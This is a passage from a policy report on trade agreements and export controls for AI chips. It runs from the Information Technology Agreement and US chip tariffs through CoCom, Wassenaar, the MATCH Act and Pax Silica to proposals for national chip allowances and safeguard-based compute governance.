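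The passive members gained more than the countries that had sought the agreement. Joining increased their exports of finished IT goods by 26 to 40 per cent and their imports of components by 26 to 60 per cent. They imported parts, assembled them and exported the finished goods, while richer members specialised in making the parts.

These results suggest why free riding has been a smaller problem than the founders feared. An outsider that taxes imported parts raises its own factories' costs, which offsets some of what it gains from duty-free access abroad. There is little econometric evidence that outsiders have profited from the participants' tariff cuts. Brazil, for example, depends on imported IT goods and charges relatively high tariffs on them. The OECD, which has modelled the effects of Brazil joining, suggests that Brazil may not be a competitive producer.

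India joined the first ITA in 1997 but is the largest economy among the members that stayed out of the Expansion. Its commerce ministry has said that the first agreement almost wiped out the country's IT industry and that China was the real winner. None of the studies above estimates the effect on India alone, so they don't show whether the ministry is right. The passive members' gains are evidence against its view, but they are an average over 28 countries, and a country without good ports, reliable electricity or cheap components could still have lost.

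Recent experience does not settle the matter either. India taxed imported phones to encourage local assembly, and Apple has moved part of its production there. But Apple has also moved production to Vietnam, an ITA member, as Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* notes. Both countries benefited from American tariffs on goods made in China, which gave Apple a reason to move production out of China regardless of the duties India and Vietnam charged.

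### Broken commitments on phones

Like India, Indonesia and Egypt drew complaints from other ITA participants for taxing imported phones. Indonesia removed its duties in September 2025, and the other participants praised it at the committee's meeting that November but still had questions about the new legislation. Egypt continued to charge additional duties on phones, which other participants said had undermined access to its market.

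It is hard to know how much the committee's questions influenced Indonesia, which was also negotiating a tariff deal with the United States that year. The committee can ask a government to explain itself, but only a formal WTO dispute can produce a ruling. A government can then leave the ruling unresolved by appealing, as India has done.

Governments are tempted to put duties on phones because these raise money from consumers and encourage assembly at home. A duty on processors or memory would raise costs for a country's own factories and data centres. Most governments therefore have less reason to break their commitments on AI chips than on phones, though the United States is a recent exception.

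### Export restrictions outside the agreement

The ITA covers only import duties, so it does not guarantee supply. If a company in Malaysia orders a server with eight H100s, Malaysia will charge no duty on it. But if the US government refuses an export licence, the server never arrives, and neither country has broken the agreement.

Governments have to raise complaints about export restrictions outside the ITA committee. The WTO's *WSIS Follow up Reporting 2025* says that the Council for Trade in Goods received a growing number of them that year, about advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and materials such as gallium and germanium. The ITA committee meanwhile worked on classification, recruiting new members and non-tariff barriers such as technical regulations. In November its members agreed to a new voluntary survey of these barriers.

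The *World Trade Report 2025* counted nearly 500 quantitative restrictions on trade in AI-related goods in 2024, up from 130 in 2012. Tariffs were falling to zero under the Expansion during part of that period, so a country seeking computing power could pay less duty but have more trouble getting the goods.

### Calls for a third agreement

DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies in Europe, wants a coalition of governments to plan a third ITA that would cover newer products and include more countries. The largest projections of its benefits come from *How Expanding the Information Technology Agreement to an "ITA-3" Would Bolster Nations'* (2023) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours the idea. ITIF estimated that a third agreement could add 208 billion dollars to US output over a decade, but only 2.8 billion to US exports of IT products. India, Kenya, Pakistan and Nigeria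 would gain most in percentage terms.

The forecast assumes that lower duties lead firms to buy more computers and that the computers make the firms more productive. This is plausible for countries that still charge high duties, but it is a model's projection, not a measured effect. The *World Trade Report 2025* found tariff ceilings of up to 45 per cent on AI-related goods in some low-income countries, so adding new members may be more valuable than covering more products.

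The ITA already covers processors, memory, servers and chipmaking machines. Longer product lists could add other equipment that AI data centres need, such as large transformers and most cooling systems. Chipmakers have more urgent concerns. In June 2026 the World Semiconductor Council reported that global chip sales had grown by 26 per cent in 2025, to 795.6 billion dollars, and asked governments for more predictable trading conditions. Its recommendations on customs and tariffs did not mention the ITA.

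On 23 June 2026 the ITA committee held an AI session sponsored by China and Thailand. In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Ambassador LI Yongjie*, China's ambassador, Li (2026), proposed that the committee study new "AI-enabling products" and welcomed Vietnam's application to join the Expansion. She also warned about unilateral export controls and said that disruption to trade in AI hardware could turn the digital divide into an "AI divide". China has an obvious interest in this argument because it is the main target of American chip controls, but it also restricts its own exports of gallium and germanium.

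Li cited the WTO's projection that AI could increase the value of world trade by up to 37 per cent by 2040. That figure is the top of a range and depends on favourable policies. The WTO valued 2023 trade in AI-related goods at 2.3 trillion dollars, and later estimated that these goods accounted for nearly half of the growth in world goods trade in the first half of 2025. The WTO's definition of these goods includes raw materials and telecommunications equipment, so AI chips make up only part of the total.

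### The US chip tariff of January 2026

The United States promised under the ITA to charge no duty on computers and their parts. On 15 January 2026 it began charging 25 per cent on some of them under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff applies to imports from all countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional tariff imposed on imports of some semiconductors* explains.

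Few American buyers have to pay the US semiconductor tariff. According to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, it covers only products that fall under three customs subheadings and contain chips within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth. It also exempts goods for seven uses, including American data centres, research, start-ups and repairs.

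The tariff mainly targets chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. Free Malaysia Today's *US sets tariff on certain chips as part of Nvidia-China deal* reports that Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales, and that the government collects this money through the tariff. An importer bringing a million dollars' worth of H200s into the United States pays 250,000 dollars if the chips are bound for Shanghai, but nothing if they are bound for a data centre in Texas.

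The import duty thus works as a tax on exports. The US Constitution forbids export taxes, which may be why the government chose an import duty instead. The duty is far above the zero rate that the United States promised under the ITA, but the people who bear the cost are mostly outside the country, so American importers have little reason to object.

The government may extend the tariff to many more products. The Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether to keep the exemption for data centres, but had published nothing by late August. That month Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* described a plan to tax finished goods that contain chips. Stan cites an estimate from an American technology industry group that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the economy 90 billion dollars a year and 243,000 jobs. The group has an interest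 in opposing the change, because its members would pay much of the tariff. By 26 November the government had not announced the broader rates, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, a Taiwanese news report.

### Special terms for Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan negotiated its terms before any broader tariff existed. Under a January 2026 agreement, a Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned output without paying Section 232 duties. Once the factory is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity (Edwards, 2026, *US Aims to Revitalize Domestic Semiconductor Sector Via Trade Deal With Taiwan*). Imports above the limit are subject to a reduced rate, which Taiwan's government says will not exceed 15 per cent.

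Suppose the factory will make 100,000 wafers a year. During construction, the company can import chips from 250,000 wafers a year duty-free. After the factory opens, the company can import chips from only 150,000, but it makes another 100,000 wafers locally, so it can still supply American customers with chips from 250,000 wafers a year without paying duty. The formula lets the company keep its customers while it moves part of its production to the United States.

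South Korea has a vaguer promise, made in a joint statement of November 2025, that its chips will receive terms no less favourable than those in future agreements covering a comparable volume of trade. The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (2026), an opinion piece by a trade lawyer, argues that the promise may be hard to enforce if Washington changes its policy. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has warned Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers that they could face tariffs of up to 100 per cent unless they invest in the United States.

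South Korea also came under pressure over its domestic investment in November 2026, when the US Trade Representative objected that state support for a planned chip cluster could cause a glut. Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (nearly 300 billion dollars) for the cluster's four factories. The United States proposed additional duties that would bring the total tariff on Korean goods to 15 per cent, and warned that the rate could rise to 25 per cent if talks did not ease its concerns, according to *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (The Korea Times, 2026). President Lee Jae Myung defended the support, and his government denied that South Korea had structural overcapacity.

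The ITA treats all WTO members equally, but under these arrangements the United States now offers duty-free access country by country and, for Taiwan, factory by factory. A chipmaker in a country without a deal has no similar claim to that access.

### Whether zero tariffs still bind large members

The proposed duties on South Korea were part of a wider plan for 14 economies under a different law, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Mint reports that the plan exempts chips, servers, smartphones and most chipmaking equipment, except that importers would pay up to 10 per cent more on technology from China. Headphones, printers, base stations and video game consoles are not exempt, although these are also on the ITA's lists. The exemptions seem to follow what American technology companies need, since the United States promised zero duties on both printers and servers.

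The United States had already put a 25 per cent duty on Chinese chips in 2018, and it doubled that duty in January 2025. It defends the Section 232 tariff as a national security measure. Other governments cannot get a final WTO ruling on that defence while the WTO's appeals body is not working. American courts have limited tariffs more effectively, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down some of Trump's earlier ones.

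Other large members have taken their commitments more seriously. The EU did not appeal the 2010 ruling on its IT duties, and China completed its tariff cuts under the Expansion in 2023. The ITA's zero rate also still applies to ordinary US duties, and the United States needs a special law and a stated justification each time it charges more.

An agreement of this kind loses some of its value if its largest members treat zero tariffs as optional. Chochua and Iodice attribute about a quarter of the benefit they found to certainty about future duties. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn warn that reversing tariff cuts could also reverse the gains in trade. A company deciding where to build a server factory must now consider what tariffs the US government might charge in five years, regardless of its WTO commitments.

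A third ITA would therefore do little for trade in AI chips with the United States unless the US government agreed to limit its use of Section 232. The government has little reason to agree while the threat of tariffs is bringing chip factories to the country.

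## What agreements restricting technology supply have achieved

CoCom, the Western embargo committee that restricted electronics sales during the Cold War, started work 46 years before governments agreed to free trade in electronics under the Information Technology Agreement (ITA). The results of such restrictions are harder to measure than those of tariff cuts, because restrictions succeed by preventing sales that would otherwise have taken place.

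### CoCom, 1950 to 1994

The United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and, later, China. Its 17 eventual members were Japan, Australia, and every NATO country except Iceland. They never signed a treaty, and each government applied the shared lists of controlled goods through its own export laws.

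One list covered arms, another nuclear goods, and a third industrial goods with military uses, such as computers, chips and machine tools. Many entries restricted only goods above a technical limit, so simpler machines could be sold freely. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, the French government had to ask the committee for an exception, and any member could refuse. Governments could approve sales of some less advanced products themselves and report them afterwards.

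The Soviet Union fell behind in computing. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first Soviet copies went into production around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. CoCom probably contributed to this delay by making Western machines, parts and factory equipment harder to get. But central planning would have held back Soviet computing anyway, and Soviet agents obtained a good deal of Western technology despite the embargo. Nobody has convincingly separated the embargo's effect from these other factors.

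CoCom's members cooperated best when they agreed about the threat. During the Korean War they adopted stricter export controls for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain wanted to trade with China and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957. CoCom had no means of punishing Britain, and most of the other members followed.

The United States added its own penalties through the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end American aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, although presidents made exceptions. In the best-known violation of the export controls, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union milling machines in the early 1980s that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had described simpler equipment in its licence application. The sale became public in 1987, and in 1988 Congress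 banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. Japan barred the company from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, and a Tokyo court fined it and convicted two of its executives. Japan and Norway also tightened their export controls.

The United States and Japan, which made almost all of the world's fastest computers, had a separate arrangement for supercomputers. It is the closest precedent for an agreement on AI chips, since it limited computing power and involved very few suppliers. In 1991 the two governments defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of 195 million theoretical operations a second. In 1994 they raised the threshold nearly eightfold, to 1,500 million, because ordinary computers were catching up.

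A country that is refused a technology may build a substitute, as India did. In the 1980s it asked for a powerful Cray supercomputer, but the United States would sell it only a weaker model, for weather forecasting and under supervision. India set up a public computing centre in 1988, which built the PARAM 8000 supercomputer in 1991 by connecting many ordinary processors, whose sale was not restricted.

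CoCom closed in March 1994. Its members no longer saw Russia as an enemy, and they wanted to trade with it.

### The US-Japan semiconductor arrangement of 1986

In the mid-1980s American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of selling memory chips below cost and complained that Japanese companies avoided buying foreign chips. The two governments signed a five-year arrangement in September 1986. Japan promised to prevent sales below cost in the United States and other countries, and to encourage purchases of foreign chips. A confidential letter mentioned a foreign share of 20 per cent of the Japanese market. In return, the United States suspended anti-dumping cases that could have led to heavy duties.

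The price rules covered DRAMs, which serve as computers' working memory, and EPROMs, which keep their data when the power is off. The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company by adding an 8 per cent profit to its costs. A company that spent $2.50 on a chip could not sell it in the United States for less than $2.70. A rival with lower costs could charge less.

The arrangement controlled prices, but it soon limited supply as well. Japanese companies could not sell everything they made at the higher prices, and cheap chips continued to reach buyers through other Asian markets. In early 1987, Japan's trade ministry, then called MITI, pressed the companies to cut production. The United States was still dissatisfied, and that April President Reagan imposed duties of 100 per cent on $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power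 tools. He lifted some of the duties later that year after chip prices in other countries had risen.

DRAM prices usually fell by about a third a year, but in 1988 they rose sharply, partly because the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement gave Japanese producers a reason to restrain output together. Demand was also booming, and some companies had trouble making the next generation of chips. The Japanese producers made large profits from the higher prices that American computer makers paid.

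The arrangement did little to bring American companies back to DRAMs. Intel and most of the others had already left the business, and only Texas Instruments and Micron still made DRAMs for sale in large numbers. American producers did better in EPROMs. The main beneficiaries in DRAMs were South Korean companies, which had made no promises about price or output. Samsung used the high prices to expand and by 1992 was the world's largest DRAM maker. Japan's share of the market fell from around 80 per cent in the late 1980s to less than half by the mid-1990s.

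The promise on market access was closer to being met. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose from less than 10 per cent in 1986 to about 14 per cent in 1991, when the governments renewed the arrangement and openly set a goal of 20 per cent by the end of 1992. The foreign share just reached that goal. Part of the increase probably came from the growing popularity of personal computers, which used American processors.

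A panel of the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, ruled in 1988 against Japan's control of prices for chips exported to countries other than the United States. The chip arrangement between the United States and Japan ended in 1996, and the two countries' chip industries helped found the World Semiconductor Council.

The United States obtained a clear promise and punished a breach within months, but the arrangement mostly failed in DRAMs because a capable producer was outside it. The high prices helped that producer expand, and a limit on AI chip exports could likewise help China expand.

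### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The countries that closed CoCom replaced it in 1996 with the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members include Russia and, since 2017, India. China, Taiwan and Israel are not members. Its founding document states that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

Wassenaar's members maintain common lists of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses, which they update by consensus. Each government decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. If the United States refuses to license the sale of a sensitive listed machine to a factory abroad, it reports the refusal to the other members. Germany can still approve essentially the same sale without consulting anyone, and has up to 60 days to report the approval. Wassenaar's members cannot block one another's sales, as CoCom's members could.

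The Wassenaar Arrangement's main achievement is its control lists. Many governments, including some non-members, copy them into national law, so exporters in Tokyo and Rotterdam mostly deal with the same definitions. But the United States wrote its controls on AI chips on its own, and the Wassenaar lists have no equivalent entry.

The need for consensus has become a serious obstacle since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western governments say that Russia has blocked most important additions to the lists. Members' discussions are confidential, so it is hard to know how many proposals would otherwise have passed. Several governments have instead acted outside the arrangement. In 2024 the United States, Britain, France and others introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology, and the United States waived its licence requirement for many exports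 to countries with equivalent rules. In September 2025 the European Union added such items to its own list.

This workaround keeps the definitions similar without giving Russia a veto. Each government can also change or drop its controls, and a country that sells the same product without restrictions faces no objection within the arrangement.

### The alignment on chipmaking equipment

The United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. American companies such as Applied Materials then risked losing sales to ASML and Tokyo Electron, which did not face the same rules. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington. They never published it, but the Japanese and Dutch rules that followed show roughly what they agreed.

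Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed in September with export rules on certain machines for depositing layers and on ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print through a film of water. Neither government named China as the target. The US, Japanese and Dutch lists overlapped but were not identical. For example, the first Dutch rule left out ASML's older NXT:1980i, which the Netherlands did not require a licence for until September 2024. Chinese manufacturers can use this machine to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times.

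Chinese companies bought large amounts of chipmaking equipment while they could. According to SEMI, the industry association for chip equipment, spending in China rose from $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and nearly $50 billion in 2024. Much of this equipment was for older kinds of chips, which the restrictions were not meant to stop. But in October 2025 the House Select Committee on China reported that the five largest toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, and blamed much of this on gaps between the national rules.

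ASML's accounts show the same rush. China provided about 14 per cent of the company's net sales in 2022 and 36 per cent in 2024. The share fell to 29.1 per cent in 2025 and should be about 20 per cent in 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Some of the decline may be because Chinese factories had stocked up.

According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), China bought more than $13 billion worth of deep ultraviolet chipmaking machines, an older type than ASML's most advanced model, between 2024 and early 2026. More than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made on such machines, which costs more and produces more defective chips than using newer equipment.

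The controls have not stopped Chinese production of AI chips, but they seem to have kept it small. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) estimates that the American licence terms of January 2026 would let China buy just under a million Nvidia H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. That implies Chinese output of fewer than 500,000, but this is a forecast, and it is hard to say how much larger the number would have been if governments had not aligned their controls. The most effective restriction was probably the Dutch government's decision in 2019, under American pressure, to block ASML's first sale to China of an extreme ultraviolet machine, which prints the finest patterns. ASML has no competitor for this machine, so one government's refusal was enough to keep it from China.

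The alignment has lasted because all three governments share some concern about China and Washington has leverage over the other two, but shifts in American policy strain it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that allies need a consistent position to follow, and that the United States has made planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan by relaxing controls on some chips while Congress pushed to tighten them. The Dutch government could reasonably question why ASML should give up sales in China when Nvidia is allowed to sell there.

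### A bill to make allies match American controls

A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would replace this voluntary alignment with a deadline, giving US officials 150 days to negotiate with allies. One of its sponsors described two gaps: Chinese companies can buy through subsidiaries and front companies, and allied firms can sell or service equipment that American firms cannot (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

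Under the Senate version, the government could extend the deadline by up to 90 days. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the first deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the extended one on 28 August. If talks had failed by then and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself.

The MATCH Act would use the foreign direct product rule, by which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. A lithography machine assembled in the Netherlands would need an American licence for export to China because it relies on some American software or parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that a company that ignored the rule could lose access to American technology, pay fines or have assets seized. The bill would also end the American practice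 of adopting stricter controls first and giving the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up.

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government wants Congress to drop the bill. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers five days later, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that relies on Politico. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič. He added that Europe's existing controls did not leak. Most of the Chinese purchases of 2023 and 2024 were legal, so they do not contradict him, but they show that sales can follow the rules and still defeat the purpose of the controls.

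ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would make China develop competing technology faster. Critics of the bill also think that if ASML could no longer repair its machines in China, engineers there might take them apart and copy them. IO+ reports that ASML could lose up to 9 billion dollars in Chinese sales, compared with the usual estimate of 1 to 1.5 billion for servicing alone. ASML could also face penalties in China, which adopted decrees in 2026 against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

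The sponsors reply that China will replace ASML's machines as soon as it can, whatever the Netherlands allows. This is plausible because Chinese policy has aimed at self-sufficiency for years. If they are right, Dassen's objection is more about how fast China progresses than about its direction, and the bill's value depends on how long a country can run a chip industry on machines it cannot replace.

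By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The earlier text would have prevented companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to let them do so with American permission. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. This ban would cover American chipmakers and require nothing of allies.

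### Pax Silica

The Trump administration has also tried to organise suppliers by invitation, through Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. It launched the coalition in December 2025, when Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed a founding declaration with representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The State Department said it wanted to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use their position to pressure others, and that it was not trying to isolate any country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

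On 15 November 2026 these six countries signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, together with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The home governments of the main memory makers signed it, but the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, did not.

Business Today reported that the declaration commits the signatories to stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of AI technology. The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is weaker. The participants reaffirm "the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies", so each keeps its own policy. They also state a common understanding of what deserves protection and resolve to set up five working groups on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, investment hubs, and security.

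The declaration's definition of sensitive technologies includes goods, software, materials and knowledge whose acquisition "by hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. An exporter could not use this definition to decide whether a particular chip needs a licence, because the text names no products or hostile actors and sets no performance threshold. The signatories also did not agree on a name for AI. The text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and a footnote explains that some participants take this to mean artificial intelligence.

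The declaration is not binding. It has no deadline, penalty or dispute procedure, and a signatory could allow chips to be resold to China without breaking its terms. Signing also did not bring better access to American chips. The day after the signing, the United States introduced extra licence requirements for chips going to five countries, including Singapore, a signatory, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

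Pax Silica's working groups could still produce a firmer agreement, and CoCom also worked without a treaty. But CoCom had detailed lists of controlled goods and a committee that reviewed sales. Before Pax Silica could limit exports, it would need at least a common list and the suppliers that haven't joined.

China's foreign ministry criticised the declaration, saying that countries should not form exclusive groups in AI. Four days after the signing, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

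### What Trump and Xi have agreed on chips

The US and Chinese presidents have met four times since October 2025 without announcing any joint limit on AI chips. The first of these meetings, in Busan, South Korea, produced a one-year trade truce. The United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. China also agreed to let Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with Chinese owners, resume exporting simple chips for cars and appliances from its Chinese factories.

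In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. He said he had told Xi, but the two governments had not negotiated the terms. The United States set a quota of half of American sales, the nearest any government has come to a numerical limit on AI chip exports to China. According to Tang and Tran, Beijing reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, and told companies to avoid foreign chips unless they needed them. Eastland reports that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under the export licences by late 2026.

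Meetings between the US and China in Beijing in May 2026 and Washington in September led to new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments also agreed in principle to explore a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

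Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. China had threatened countermeasures, but in its account of the meeting it called for cooperation to keep AI under human control and did not mention chip controls. Minerals also gave China leverage, since its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

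Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would require or when the governments would negotiate them. Trump also said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he warned that China would then make its own. Both were American policy positions that he could change without consulting Xi.

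### Products, suppliers and penalties compared

| Arrangement | Was the product defined? | Were the main suppliers inside? | Was there a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Yes, in detailed lists | Mostly | Only under members' own laws |
| US-Japan, 1986 | Yes, two kinds of memory chip | No, South Korea stayed out | Yes, American tariffs |
| Wassenaar | Yes, in detailed lists | Many, but not China or Taiwan | No |
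| US, Japan and Netherlands, 2023 | Yes, in three different national lists | Yes, for the most advanced equipment | No, but the MATCH Act would add one |
| Pax Silica | No | Some, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan | No |

The understandings between Trump and Xi are not in the table because they contain no common restriction on chips to compare.

A good product definition seems necessary but achieves little by itself. Wassenaar's lists are as detailed as CoCom's were, yet each member decides for itself what to export. Including the main suppliers has made more difference. The growth of Samsung, which was outside the 1986 arrangement, undermined it despite heavy penalties. The refusal to sell China extreme ultraviolet machines has held since 2019 because only ASML makes them.

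The evidence on penalties is less clear. Japan punished Toshiba Machine under its own laws, but in these cases the United States, acting alone, imposed the penalties that crossed borders. American penalties worked on Japan in 1987, when it depended on the United States for both exports and defence. They might work on the Netherlands now, but the allies would be obeying an American rule and would have reason to look for suppliers outside American control. None of these arrangements included a penalty that all members had agreed on in advance and that also applied to the United States.

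No known agreement between states limits how many AI chips a country may buy, make or hold. CoCom and its successors restricted types of product, and the 1986 arrangement set prices.

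## Choosing how to limit chip exports between states

Researchers and American officials have devised several ways for governments to limit the flow of AI chips between countries. Governments could agree to license sales, to sell no more than a fixed number of chips, or to sell only to countries with safeguards. They could also cap everyone's training runs, sell on set terms, or stop making the chips.

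### A shared control list with national licences

Under the lightest obligation, governments agree on which chips need an export licence, and each decides whom to license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this in its "Compute Pause Button", a plan for halting training runs above an agreed size. The plan combines limits built into the chips, records of who holds them, and legal controls on exports and production. Its example thresholds for a pause are 10^25 operations for a single run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s.

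Under the plan, a council of governments would set the technical thresholds for exports, keep the control list up to date and sort buyers into classes. National agencies would grant or refuse each licence, as they do under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Unlike Wassenaar, the plan would also limit how many chips each buyer may have.

That limit matters because a list restricts which types of chip can be exported, not how many. Suppose a company orders 10,000 H100s from each of three participating countries. Each licensing office sees a moderate order and approves it. The company ends up with 30,000 chips, which could carry out about 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The offices would notice the total only if they kept a common record of licences.

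Governments can easily start a shared list because they already have the laws and staff, and they can extend it quickly. American licence requirements for AI chips covered about 40 countries before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). That month the United States added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

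Such a list usually fails because one member approves a sale another has refused. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, partly addresses this by having members consult the one that refused a sale before they approve essentially the same one. CoCom gave every member a veto. A chip agreement could require consultation without going that far, but consultation will not keep chips scarce if most members want to sell.

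### A numerical allowance for each country

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on chip exports was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025. It divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy AI chips with few limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy almost none. Each country in the large middle group, which included India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

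790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

In 100 days, 50,000 H100s could carry out about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI had required developers to report a training run. The allowance was set in TPP, so it did not grow as chips improved. A country could use it for 50,000 H100s or for about 22,000 of the newer B200s.

Countries could import more chips than their allowances alone permitted. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's allowance, so 30 such buyers could have doubled the country's total. Companies that met American security standards could apply for their own allowances, which reached about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies could also build in the middle group if they kept no more than 7 per cent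 of their AI computing power in any one of those countries.

With an allowance, buyers know in advance how many chips they can get, and suppliers have a total to check sales against. Allowances also invite disputes about fairness. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, India and Luxembourg had the same allowance, or about 35 H100s per million people in India and 75,000 in Luxembourg. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the restrictions varied with perceived risk. But the groups also split the European Union, with ten members in the top group and 17 in the middle one, and the European Commission objected. In a joint agreement, countries would probably spend much of the negotiation arguing for a higher allowance or a better group.

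Nobody knows whether the caps would have worked, because the Commerce Department announced two days before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office noted that the rule nevertheless remained law and concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026 and replaced a worldwide licence requirement with narrower controls, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

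A country that had planned its data centres around the American allowance would thus have lost it through a press release. Under an agreement among several suppliers, one government could not cancel the allowances for everyone. But the suppliers would need to keep a joint count of chips delivered and agree on whether exceptions like the American ones counted towards the total.

### Chips in return for safeguards

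Suppliers could instead let any country that regulates AI properly buy as many chips as it wants. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls this a Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Parties to the NPT restrict exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Belfield's proposal, participants would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless a new International AI Agency had found its safeguards adequate.

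If Saudi Arabia wanted 100,000 chips, it would first have to regulate the largest training runs (those above about 10^26 operations in Belfield's paper). Developers might have to assess the risks before a run, protect the model from theft and let independent testers examine it before release. Once the agency had checked that the regulatory system worked, suppliers could ship the chips. If Saudi Arabia later stopped enforcing its rules, suppliers would withhold the next order until it complied again.

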